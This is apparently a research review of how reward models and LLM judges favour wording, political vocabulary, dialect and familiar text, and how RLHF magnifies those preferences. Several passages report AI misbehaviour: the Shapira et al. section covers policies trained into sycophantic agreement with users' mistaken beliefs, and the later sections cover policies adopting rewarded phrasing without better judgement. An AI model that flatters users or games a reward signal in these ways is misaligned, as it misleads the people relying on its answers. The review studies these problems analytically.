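Both experiments test the opinions a model generates rather than how it scores someone else's text, so the results may not apply to preference models.

A chatbot might follow a user's terms because they reveal the user's politics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) varied who appeared to be asking a set of survey questions, from a progressive Democrat to a conservative Republican. As the apparent asker became more conservative, every model's answers moved steadily, or almost steadily, from the Democratic side towards the Republican side. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a similar effect when users stated their ideology. Among the models they could test, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points.

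A preference model with the same habit would favour replies in the user's vocabulary, whichever side it came from. A preference model might instead favour one side's vocabulary whoever was asking, or ignore political vocabulary. Experiments on chatbots' answers can't distinguish these possibilities, because the contested terms are in the question and not in competing replies.

Even the same model can behave differently when it answers questions and when it judges arguments. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five LLMs on questions that divide people, including political controversies, moral dilemmas and matters of taste. As answerers, the models could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As judges, they assessed arguments of up to 100 words for each side, written by another copy of the same model. They either scored each argument from 0 to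 10 or compared the two and chose a winner or a tie.

The models were mostly neutral when answering questions but took sides much more often when judging arguments. In direct comparisons, neutrality fell for all five models on all ten datasets. When they scored the arguments separately, neutrality fell on controversial questions but rose on questions about ambiguous language. A chatbot that declines to take sides in its answers may therefore still take them when it produces preference labels.

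These results do not establish that the judges favoured a position. Radharapu and colleagues measured neutrality as the share of ties, so a judge that picked winners at random would count as taking a side every time. Reasoning and presentation also affected the judgments, and the model may have written a better argument for one side than for the other. GPT-4o gave one-word answers such as "Yes" and "No" very low scores and showed almost no preference between them. The researchers varied the stance without controlling the wording, which leaves the same ambiguity as in TwinViews.

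Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used judges to score political texts, but for stance rather than quality. The judges were not told which terms the question had used, but an answer might repeat them, so a judge could rate it as further to one side because of its vocabulary even if its position had not changed. This cannot explain the multiple-choice results, which needed no judge. In a sample of 200 written answers, people's ratings correlated well with the judges' median (0.85), but repeated terms could have influenced people too. The open-weight models' reversal rate for written answers ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge.

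LLM judges may also rate an answer as slanted when researchers consider it balanced. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judges gave average scores of 50.1 to a left-leaning answer, −62.3 to a right-leaning one and 15.5 to a balanced one, with positive scores meaning left. Either the judges scored the balanced answer too far left or it did lean slightly left. A constant error would cancel out when researchers compare two sets of answers, but an error that depends on the answers' vocabulary would not.

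In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian (2025) had ten reward models score every possible reply of a single word or word fragment to prompts about values. The scores were sensitive to the framing of the prompt in ways that resemble human biases, and they tended to be too high for common words. This could favor one side's political term if it is much more common than the other side's, but the experiment did not compare different political terms for the same thing.

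### Crossing position with vocabulary

The two-by-two design, in which each position appears in both sides' vocabulary, is needed to separate the two explanations for the TwinViews result. A limited search of research preprints found no study that applied this design to reward models or LLM judges. Loi's experiment with arguments from CODEPINK and College Republicans has a similar structure, but it crosses arguments with sources instead of positions with vocabularies.

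Research on moral reframing also addresses a similar question. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the moral language in a scenario predicted whether models would judge an action permissible, and that the pattern differed between languages. However, the models judged actions rather than the quality of arguments, and the scenarios could differ in substance as well as in moral language.

*The Moral Debater* (2022) varied the stance and moral framing of arguments independently, but its judges were people. Liberals and conservatives ranked machine-written arguments for positions they supported and positions they opposed. One version of each argument appealed to values such as loyalty and authority, another appealed to care and fairness, and a third had no prescribed moral framing. Conservatives ranked one of the two morally framed versions first 75% of the time, and liberals did so 63%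 of the time. Random ranking would give 67%. The same design would work for preference models, though changing the moral framing changes an argument's reasons as well as its vocabulary.

While checking the TwinViews dataset, Fulay and colleagues found a few statements that expressed one side's view in the other's style, which would suit a stricter test. One supports school choice, a conservative cause, on the grounds that parents should be free to choose early education that fits "their values and preferences". The researchers considered this wording more typical of the left. Statements like this one should score about the same as conservative statements in conservative language if a reward model responds mainly to position, and closer to left-leaning statements if it responds mainly to vocabulary.

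## Training data and model internals: where the preferences come from

A preference model starts as a language model pretrained to predict a huge body of text, and is then trained on preference labels to score responses. A preference for one wording could come from the labels, if annotators tended to choose that wording. It could also be left over from pretraining. Or the model might favour familiar text, meaning text it can easily predict. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the evidence for them ranges from correlations to experiments that changed the training.

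### Labels that favour lists and jargon

Bharadwaj and colleagues searched for their five attributes in a sample of 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the preference dataset used to train all four of their reward models and many other leading ones. Among pairs in which only one reply had a given attribute, annotators chose the structured reply 65.5% of the time and the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time.

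The imbalance for jargon is small. If 500 of the pairs differed in jargon, for example, the margin of error would be about 4.4 points either way, and 54.4% would barely be distinguishable from an even split. The comparison also doesn't control for other differences, and replies with jargon may have been more expert in other ways. A reward model can still learn from the pattern, though.

Labels that favour lists about two-thirds of the time could produce a reward model that chooses lists nine times out of ten in a rewriting test, even if the model learned the preference at its actual strength. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a bonus of about 0.64 points for structure would make otherwise equal replies win 65.5% of the time. Differences in content often outweigh such a bonus in training data, but the two replies in a rewriting test have nearly the same content, so the bonus decides almost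 every pair.

Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that the models exaggerate. For each rewritten pair, they measured how much more of an attribute one reply had than the other, and correlated this with which reply won. The average correlation over the five attributes was +0.36 for the reward models' choices and −0.12 for people's. The models tended to choose the reply with more of the attribute, while people had a slight tendency to choose the one with less.

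However, the people who judged the rewritten pairs did not annotate the training data, and their tastes may have differed from the annotators'. They chose the reply with jargon in only about a fifth of pairs, whereas the annotators had chosen it in just over half and the reward models scored it higher in just under half. The reward models were therefore much closer to their training labels than to the new raters. This fits well with the explanation that the preference for jargon comes from the labels, but the evidence is only correlational.

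Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models further on pairs in which the rejected reply had extra jargon, length or another of five attributes, and the models' skew towards all five fell. New labels can therefore change these preferences, though this does not establish that the original labels created them.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, come closer to the original cause because they added no new pairs. They estimated how each Skywork pair affected a reward model's performance on a benchmark, then trained a model with more weight on some pairs and less on others. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on questions where style points towards the wrong answer, and overall accuracy held steady. The reward model's reliance on style therefore depends heavily on the weight given to each existing pair.

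The researchers calculated these weights for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The same weights worked for smaller and larger Gemma 2 models, but only partly for a Llama model. The effect of a training pair seems to depend partly on the model trained on it.

### Too few labels on African American English

Preference data may also teach a reward model very little about a dialect. *Rejected Dialects* found public training data for 13 of its 17 reward models and ran its AAE classifier on up to 30,000 texts sampled from each dataset. The classifier's average AAE probability for each model's training data was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.06 for ordinary RewardBench replies and 0.39 for AAE written by people.

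Even with an average this low, a small share of the texts could be in AAE. If AAE texts score 0.39 and all others score 0.05, an average of 0.06 would mean that about 3% of the texts are in AAE. But the true score of the other texts is unknown, so the share could be zero.

The researchers suggest that the scarcity of AAE in training data could partly explain why reward models were less accurate on it. Scarcity is a less convincing explanation for a consistent penalty, because a model that has seen few AAE replies has also seen few labels against them. The results for individual models do not support it either. On the machine-translated pairs, the five models whose training data scored 0.07 or 0.08 preferred SAE slightly more (average d of 0.79) than the eight whose data scored 0.05 or 0.06 (0.67). Scarcity predicts the opposite, though the range of scores is too narrow for a good test.

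Two of the 17 reward models were trained on the same preference data but started from different language models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B. On the machine-translated pairs, the Mistral model's preference for SAE was 1.03 and the Gemma model's was 0.58. On the human-written pairs, the Mistral model slightly favoured SAE (0.08) and the Gemma model slightly favoured AAE (−0.17). The labels can't explain these differences because both models had the same ones. The base model may not be the whole reason, since the two also differ in size and perhaps in training settings.

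### What a reward model inherits from its base model

Christian had found a similar difference in the earlier study that scored every possible one-word reply. The same developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama model scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

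In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated where this difference comes from. They had ten leading reward models, each based on Gemma or Llama, score every word in their vocabularies as a reply to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for something good, such as the greatest thing ever, and half for something bad, such as the worst. The researchers then compared the ranks of words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to study values. One dictionary covers agency (individual goals, as in "success") and communion (relationships, as in "friends"). The other covers five moral concerns. The table shows which family's reward models ranked each kind of word higher.

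| Words about | Higher rank as a good thing | Higher rank as a bad thing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

The differences for agency and communion were moderate (d of 0.40 to 0.43) and reversed when the prompt asked for something bad. They should reverse if the scores reflect values, because a model that scores freedom highly as the greatest thing should not also score it highly as the worst. The ranks for authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse. That looks more like a preference for the words themselves, although a mixture of positive and negative words in those lists could have the same effect.

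Each family favours one conservative concern (authority or loyalty) and one left-wing concern (care or fairness), so neither family's preferences match a single political side.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the underlying language models. They compared the log probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. For good things, Llama ranked the agency words higher and Gemma ranked the communion words higher. The rankings were reversed for bad things. Both the chat versions and the versions that had only been pretrained showed this pattern.

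To search the whole vocabulary for differences, they treated the gap between the two language models as if it were a reward. Let p be the probability that Gemma assigns to a word and q the probability that Llama assigns to it. Then

score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The second factor has the same form as the DPO score, with Gemma as the model before training and Llama as the model after it. The first factor prevents words that neither model would use from dominating the results. If p is one in a billion and q is one in a million, the difference in logs is 6.9, but the score is almost zero. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.6, the difference is only 1.1, but the score is 0.44.

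As an answer to what the greatest thing ever is, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 words and fragments, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of a Gemma 2 and a Llama 3 chat model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

The language models' probabilities correlate with the reward models' scores. To test for a causal effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the Gemma and Llama chat versions, with identical data and settings. On Skywork's roughly 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama model did the same for words such as "families", but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

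They repeated the comparison with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but it took around 100,000 pairs to largely remove the gap. However, reward models built on Qwen, which favoured communion more strongly than those built on Gemma, still differed from both other families after 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because the training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

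These runs show that the choice of base model affects the scores. They don't fully isolate the effect of pretraining, since the two models also differ in size, design and chat training, and nobody varied the pretraining text. But the gap also appeared in the versions without chat training, so pretraining is the most likely source.

The runs are less informative about wording, because "love" and "freedom" are different answers to the question and a preference between them concerns content. Christian and colleagues did not test whether a reward model also inherits a preference between two ways of giving the same answer.

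*RewardBench 2* (2025) has some evidence more closely related to style. The researchers had reward models rank replies from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked replies from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did, and differences in training data did not explain this. The replies differed in content as well as style, so the cause could be shared values or each reward model's familiarity with its own family's writing.

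### Text that is easy to predict

Researchers usually measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of T word fragments, x₁ to x_T,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier fragments) )

If a model assigns a probability of 1/4 to every fragment, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing each fragment from four equally likely options.

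Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used perplexity to explain why LLM judges favour their own replies. They had eight models judge pairs of replies from 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which people had already voted. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other reply.

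Part of that 52-point gap may reflect the quality of the replies. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of these pairs, and some of the votes in the other 12% may have been mistakes that a good judge would not repeat. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes a related criticism of the usual measure of self-preference, which compares the scores a judge gives its own replies with the scores it gives others'. When the judge's own replies are better, this measure counts the difference in quality as bias.

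Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two replies, which they could do for six open models. Four of the six favoured the low-perplexity reply more strongly than people did, as did several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models added later. For most of the judges, it made little difference whether they had written the low-perplexity reply themselves. Self-preference might therefore be a side effect of familiarity, since models usually find their own text easy to predict. But GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, could not be tested this way because its developer does not release the necessary probabilities.

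*Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. Three models checked solutions and were more likely to call a solution wrong when its perplexity was higher. Both findings are only correlations, because neither study changed a text's perplexity while keeping its quality the same. Hard-to-predict text may have other faults that a judge notices and a human voter does not.

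For reward models, the evidence is weaker. Christian's earlier study found that all ten reward models scored more common words higher as answers to "the best thing ever". But common words also tend to be more positive. After adjustment for positivity, the effect remained in only two models for "the best thing ever" and in eight for "the worst thing ever".

### Does familiarity explain the preference for English?

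*Fairness or Fluency?* tested whether judges prefer English answers only because those answers have lower perplexity. The answers came from a multiple-choice test in 15 languages. An answer can have high perplexity just because a model would have phrased it differently, so the researchers first had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's style. They then measured the perplexity of the part that contained the answer.

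The judge's preference correlated at only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity, which accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation. A statistical model of the judge's preferences fitted better when it included the language of the answers as well as perplexity. The improvement was largest for Yoruba and much smaller for Chinese. The researchers conclude that perplexity cannot fully explain the bias towards English.

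This conclusion depends on perplexity measuring familiarity well across languages, which is doubtful. When Yang translated reasoning problems from English into Khmer, a language with far less training text, the translations typically had about 0.4 times the perplexity of the originals. One likely reason is that models split unfamiliar scripts into many tiny pieces, most of which are easy to guess from the piece before. If perplexity misses much of what makes a language unfamiliar, the language variable in the second statistical model will include the effect of the rest. The researchers acknowledge that errors in measuring perplexity could exaggerate the role of language.

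### Does familiarity explain the treatment of AAE?

Perplexity should work better for dialects, because AAE and SAE share a script and most of their words. Yang found that nine base models had a higher prediction loss on AAE versions of reasoning problems than on SAE versions. The average difference was 0.56 nats, which is equivalent to about 75% higher perplexity.

This extra loss does not seem to come from the difficulty of the problems. The gradients for the two versions of a problem were about equally dissimilar whether or not the model could solve it in both dialects (a correlation of −0.01). Yang also tested whether the cause was the way models split words, since they divide AAE into slightly more fragments. When nine chat models read the problems one character at a time, their predictions of what came next were still less certain in AAE in 93% of pairs, and the accuracy gap between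 dialects grew in five models and shrank in four. This causal test suggests that the problem lies mostly in what the models have learned. But it changed only how the models read the text, so word-splitting during training could still have contributed.

AAE is therefore less familiar to these models, and if reward models simply favor familiar text, they should give it lower scores. Yang's reward models gave higher scores to isolated dialect words, which fits poorly with this explanation but doesn't refute it, because Yang did not report how probable each word was as a reply, and "wanna" may be at least as familiar as "Calculate".

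Two studies together give stronger evidence against the account. Yang found that each of the 2,019 AAE tweets typically had 2.9 times the perplexity of its SAE translation. The same tweets make up most of the human-written pairs in *Rejected Dialects*, and nine of the 17 reward models favoured AAE on those pairs. If low perplexity reliably raised a reward model's score, nearly all 17 should have favoured SAE. The two studies used different models, and the missing prompts may have made the scores arbitrary, but familiarity was clearly not the main influence on them.

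Familiarity may matter more for LLM judges. It could explain why they rate the AAE versions of these tweets lower, but so could stereotypes learned in pretraining.

A language model's internal activity also clearly reflects dialect. Yang trained a simple classifier on the activity of nine chat models just before they answered, and it identified the dialect of the question with at least 99% accuracy for every model. That does not mean the models use the information, since a reward model could encode that a reply is in AAE and still ignore this when scoring it.

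Researchers can test whether a score depends on some piece of information by removing that information and seeing if the score changes. Fein and colleagues did this for several attributes other than dialect. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that best separated hedged answers from plain ones, and removing it reduced the penalty for hedging. The same method worked for length. These results are causal evidence that the scores relied on those signals. The method did not work well for sycophancy or for the phrasing of particular model families, which seem to depend on more complicated patterns. Neither Fein and colleagues nor Yang removed the dialect signal from a reward model. Removing it and rescoring matched replies in AAE and SAE would show how much of the score difference comes from recognising the dialect.

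## Training experiments: what a policy learns when wording is rewarded

Training a policy on a reward model's scores can turn a slight preference for one wording into a habit. The size of a wording's effect on the scores therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on a chatbot's replies.

### How a small bonus grows

A policy trained only to raise its score can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and training maximises

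average score − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets the strength of the penalty. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain, the best possible policy under this objective has a simple form. In the notation used here, with π₀ for the starting policy,

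π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we divide one reply's probability by another's. Suppose that a wording adds a bonus b to the score of every reply that uses it, and that replies with and without it are equally good. Then

odds of the wording after training = odds before training × exp(b / β)

If b is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the odds that the policy uses the wording rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A policy that used the wording in half its replies before training would end up using it in 88%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reply with the same bonus would win only 55% of comparisons with otherwise equal replies. The table shows other cases, all with β at 0.1.

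| Bonus | Comparisons won | Share after training, from 50% | From 10% | From 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 62% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 88% | 45% | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 99% | 94% | 60% |

If β were 1, a policy that started out using the wording half the time would end up using it as often as the wording wins comparisons. Any smaller β magnifies the preference.

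The effect of a penalty also depends on a wording's starting share. A penalty of 0.2 would cut a wording's share from 50% to 12%, but a wording that starts at 1% would lose less than one percentage point. Chatbots seldom write in AAE unprompted, so even a large penalty for AAE replies might hardly change what users see.

Wording can change a policy a great deal even if the strong thesis is false. Suppose that correct answers score 1 point more than wrong ones, and formal answers score 0.2 points more than casual ones. Content then matters five times as much as wording, but the policy can gain both rewards by writing answers that are correct and formal. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000 and the odds of a formal one by 7.4, so the policy becomes almost always correct and mostly formal.

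### From the formula to real training

The formula describes an ideal that real training only approaches. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses similar reasoning and notes that the actual change depends on the model's capacity, the training algorithm and how scores vary across replies.

The assumption of equal quality also matters. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a trait more common exactly when replies with the trait have a higher average exp(r/β) than replies without it. When β is small, the highest-scoring replies dominate this average, so a few outstanding casual answers could make casual wording more common even if formal answers score higher on average.

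They tested whether the average gap in scores still predicts the direction of change. The trait was agreement with a user's mistaken belief, a matter of content, but their theorem applies to any trait. For each question, they compared the scores of 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a policy write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a simple substitute for training. Choosing from more replies increased agreement on the questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

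The size of the change is harder to predict than its direction. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) gave a reward model a preference for a distinctive kind of reply when the prompt included a marked document. The preference measured about 0.5 in the reward model but only 0.08 to 0.12 in the policy trained on its scores, or 17 to 23% as much. However, the reward model's figure compares scores for the same reply under different prompts, so part of it may be a shift that applies to all replies to a prompt, which doesn't affect training.

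Changing the reward can also affect a model's answers on topics outside the training data. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, had LLMs score replies to political questions on many criteria, including how far each reply argued a liberal or a conservative case. The reward was a weighted sum of these scores. The researchers varied the weights on liberal and conservative argument while keeping the questions and candidate replies the same, then fine-tuned three models on the highest-scoring reply to each question. As the weights moved towards conservative argument, all three models' answers became more conservative, even on topics they had not seen in training.

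This is good evidence that a political tilt in the reward causes one in the policy. The evidence doesn't separate position from vocabulary, because an LLM measured the tilt by judging whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each answer more.

### Favoured words in released models

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for magnification in a released model. They had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue almost 10,000 medical abstracts. One version had only been pretrained, while the other had also had instruction tuning and preference training. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the pretrained version's output and 124.9 times per million in the other's, about 29 times as often.

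Juzek and Ward then asked people to choose between two abstracts on the same subject, one with many of the words that the trained version favoured and one with few. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices were for the abstract with more of these words. They suggest that training magnifies slight preferences like this one.

However, the evidence for a preference is weak. The statistical model, which allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, gives a margin of error of about 3 points, so people may have had no preference. The results for "nuanced", the most overused word, also fit the explanation poorly. When the word-heavy abstract contained it, people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time.

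Even if the 52.4% preference were real, it would be too small to explain a 29-fold increase under the settings used above. It corresponds to a bonus of about 0.1, which would multiply the odds by 2.6 if β were 0.1. A factor of 29 would require a β of about 0.03, assuming the whole bonus came from a single word. Instruction tuning or other differences between the two versions may explain some of the increase.

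OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a clearer case, because the company could inspect the reward. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. Investigators traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. When they compared replies to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", the replies with these words scored higher on this reward in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

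The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common there as in other replies. Its instructions asked for playful language, which probably explains part of the difference. But during training, mentions also rose by almost the same proportion in replies without those instructions, where the reward never applied. OpenAI thinks later training on the model's own replies helped spread the habit. A reward meant for one kind of user or task may therefore affect everyone's replies.

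### Rewarding good arguments

A policy rewarded for arguing well may learn only how good arguments sound. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, the Google DeepMind study of moral dilemmas, comes close to testing this directly.

The researchers took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*, and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both duties in each dilemma. They then prompted a small Gemma 4 model to resolve every dilemma under each of five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt and judged them itself, comparing all 28 pairs in both orders.

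The judge's instructions listed 15 aspects of argument quality, from the relevance of the premises to the handling of objections, and barred it from considering length or writing style beyond what those aspects required. A verdict that changed with the order of the arguments counted as a tie. The arguments that won most often received the highest reward, after a deduction for length. A KL penalty (β = 0.02) kept the policy close to its starting point.

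The policy went through all the dilemmas twice, and the researchers compared its second set of answers with its first on 101 features of language and layout. Uses of "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation. Much of that rise came from the answers getting longer, from 780 to 1,078 words over training. The rise was 0.26 standard deviations after adjustment for length. "Because" and "though" became less common, while "thus" became more common. "May" and "might" also became more frequent, so the answers were not simply more dogmatic.

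To see whether the reward drove these changes, the researchers checked which features went with higher rewards among the eight answers to each prompt. Of the 58 features that changed in the same direction in three separate training runs, half had a statistically significant link to the reward, and 82% of that half moved in the rewarded direction. If the reward had no influence, we would expect about 50%. Some changes had other causes, since bullet points became more common even though the reward slightly disfavoured them.

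One of the three runs used machine-written dilemmas instead of literary ones. It produced most of the same changes at nearly the same strength, so the new register didn't come from the novels.

The researchers then tested the policy's moral judgement on tasks it had not trained on.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
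| Advice to a user is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, whichever side that is | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the policy was more decisive, and the order of the options affected it less than half as often as before. But it was just as likely to side with the person telling the story. It also accepted users' framing more often and did slightly worse on fables, the only test with a clear right answer. The policy rated its own answers for indirectness and framing, but a larger model that rated the same answers found changes in the same directions. The larger model's ratings put acceptance of framing much higher (54.3% before training and 58.6% after), so the levels in the table are unreliable.

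Training changed how the policy spoke but did not improve its judgement on any of these tests. If the reward had mainly taught it to weigh duties and question premises, its judgement should have improved on at least some of them. The steadier verdicts are not good evidence of better reasoning either, because four well-chosen examples in the prompt reduced order-dependent verdicts to 2.1% without training.

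The judge was not obviously superficial, though. On arguments written by people, the verdicts that stayed the same when the arguments were shown in reverse order matched human ratings 78.5% of the time. The judge also gave separate verdicts on logic, rhetoric and dialectic (how well an argument helps to resolve the issue). On the policy's own answers, the reward correlated most strongly with dialectic (0.94), then logic (0.68) and rhetoric (0.53). The judge may have been rewarding substance that didn't carry over to the other tests. Alternatively, a firm tone may have raised its dialectic ratings too, since the same model gave all the verdicts. No person rated the policy's arguments, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

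The correlation between "must" and the reward also doesn't show that the word itself raises the reward, because better arguments may contain more conclusions about what someone must do. Comparing the judge's scores for the same argument written with and without such words would isolate their effect.

The experiment was narrow. The model was small and judged its own work, so a stronger, independent judge might have rewarded different features. The only task asked the policy to argue from an assigned framework, which may be poor practice for deciding what is right. The researchers trained each version only once.

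### Answers to different groups

Demir and colleagues studied how training changes a policy's answers when a prompt mentions race or gender. Their reward model gives slightly higher scores to replies written for the group in the prompt, which is the own-prompt bonus described earlier. In the formula above, with β at 0.1, the gender bonus of 0.15 would raise the share of tailored replies from 50% to 82%. This is only an illustration, because their settings were different.

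The experiment began by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10,000 conversations that mentioned no people. The resulting policy treated groups alike but was not very helpful. It was then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO, using pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender and called for the same answer.

The policy's scores rose during training, and it learned to write different answers depending on the race or gender in the prompt. To compare answers written for two groups, the researchers swapped the gendered or racial words and used the reward model to score both answers under the same prompt. Before training, the two scored about the same. After training, the answers written for the group in the prompt scored clearly higher.

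Three LLM judges also rated whether each answer's advice, tone and assumptions about the user's ability would stay the same for the other group, and whether the answer commented on race or gender without being asked. Ratings fell on all four measures. Agreement among the judges was only fair after adjustment for chance, but averaging the ratings over many answers reduces the noise.

In one pair of prompts, the researchers asked a policy what a male or a female "change management executive" does. They had trained the policy with one of their countermeasures, which limited the problem without preventing it. The policy gave a mostly generic job description for the man, but for the woman it described a role centred on "gender inclusivity and equality". Changing one word in a prompt can therefore change the content of the answer as well as its wording.

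The policy looked less biased after ordinary GRPO than before it on BBQ, a common multiple-choice test of bias, so the test did not reveal the problem. Developers who rely on such tests could overlook differences that appear only in longer answers.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can widen differences between groups, but it doesn't fully establish the cause because it didn't include a policy trained with a reward model that lacked the bonus. The starting policy was also unusually even-handed, so the same training might widen the differences less in an ordinary chatbot.

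### Preference training and hidden dialect bias

Training has had much less effect on hidden associations with AAE. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies, using three different algorithms. They repeated the training with other datasets and with a Mistral model. Before and after, they applied Hofmann and colleagues' test, scoring each personality trait as follows:

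association = average of log( probability of the trait after the AAE text / probability after the SAE text )

A score above zero links the trait to AAE. Llama 3 initially linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits to AAE, and neutral ones to SAE. None of the algorithms changed this pattern much.

The table shows how far the scores for personality traits moved after DPO, on tweets paired with their SAE translations.

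| Model and training data | Average change |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, original data | +0.175 |
| Llama 3, instruction tuning first | +0.053 |
| Llama 3, data translated into AAE | +0.157 |
| Llama 3, half translated and half original | +0.106 |
| Mistral, original data | +0.044 |

An increase of 0.175 makes a trait about 19% more likely after AAE text, relative to SAE text. The spread across traits, which the researchers label a standard deviation, was only 0.031, so nearly all traits, good and bad, moved by a similar amount and the stereotype remained intact. Instruction tuning beforehand made the associations even harder to change.

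Like the earlier comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, these results suggest that preference training leaves hidden associations in place. Here the researchers controlled the training themselves, so other differences between models can't explain the result. But they updated only a small set of added parameters, and full training might have had a larger effect. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3, which had far more training, showed a flatter pattern but linked almost every trait more strongly to SAE.

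The lack of change doesn't contradict the odds calculation, because nothing in this training clearly rewarded one dialect over the other. The original data contained few direct comparisons between AAE and SAE, and in the translated data both replies in a pair were in AAE. The test also measured the models' associations with people who write in AAE, not how often the models write in it. To find out whether a dialect penalty affects a chatbot's replies, researchers would need to train a policy on scores that favour SAE and compare how it answers AAE speakers before and after training.

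## Trials of methods to make scores follow content

Researchers have tried to reduce the effect of wording in the preference data, inside a finished reward model, during policy training, and while a finished model is running. Most of the methods weaken the bias they target with little loss of general accuracy. But most target length, tone or stated identity, and methods that work on those may not work on dialect or political vocabulary.

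### Adding pairs to the preference data

One way to correct a reward model is to train it further on pairs in which the rejected reply has the unwanted wording. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with Skywork pairs in which neither reply had a given attribute, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o add the attribute to the rejected reply and left the chosen reply unchanged. They then trained their reward models on the new pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

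Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The results varied greatly by attribute.

| Attribute | Change in miscalibration (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List structure | +4.7 |

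The largest gain was for vagueness, which is a matter of content, and the average improvement across the other four attributes was only 3 points. The result for lists got worse because the models' preference for lists was already about as strong as people's, and the training lowered it anyway. The rise for sycophancy is weaker evidence because the human raters agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict.

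Overcorrection is a natural result of pairs built this way. Suppose the chosen reply is better by q points, and the reward model adds w points to any reply with jargon. In the new pairs only the rejected reply has jargon, so

one-sided loss = −log σ(q − w)

This loss keeps falling as w becomes more negative, so training on these pairs doesn't stop w at zero. Only the ordinary pairs and the limited amount of training limit how negative w becomes.

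Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on identity markers. They made three copies of each training example, put a randomly drawn pair of markers on the two replies in each copy, and kept the original label. A marker such as "I am a woman" was then as likely to appear on the better reply as on the worse one. When only one of the two replies has the marker, the average loss is

balanced loss = −½ log σ(q − w) − ½ log σ(q + w)

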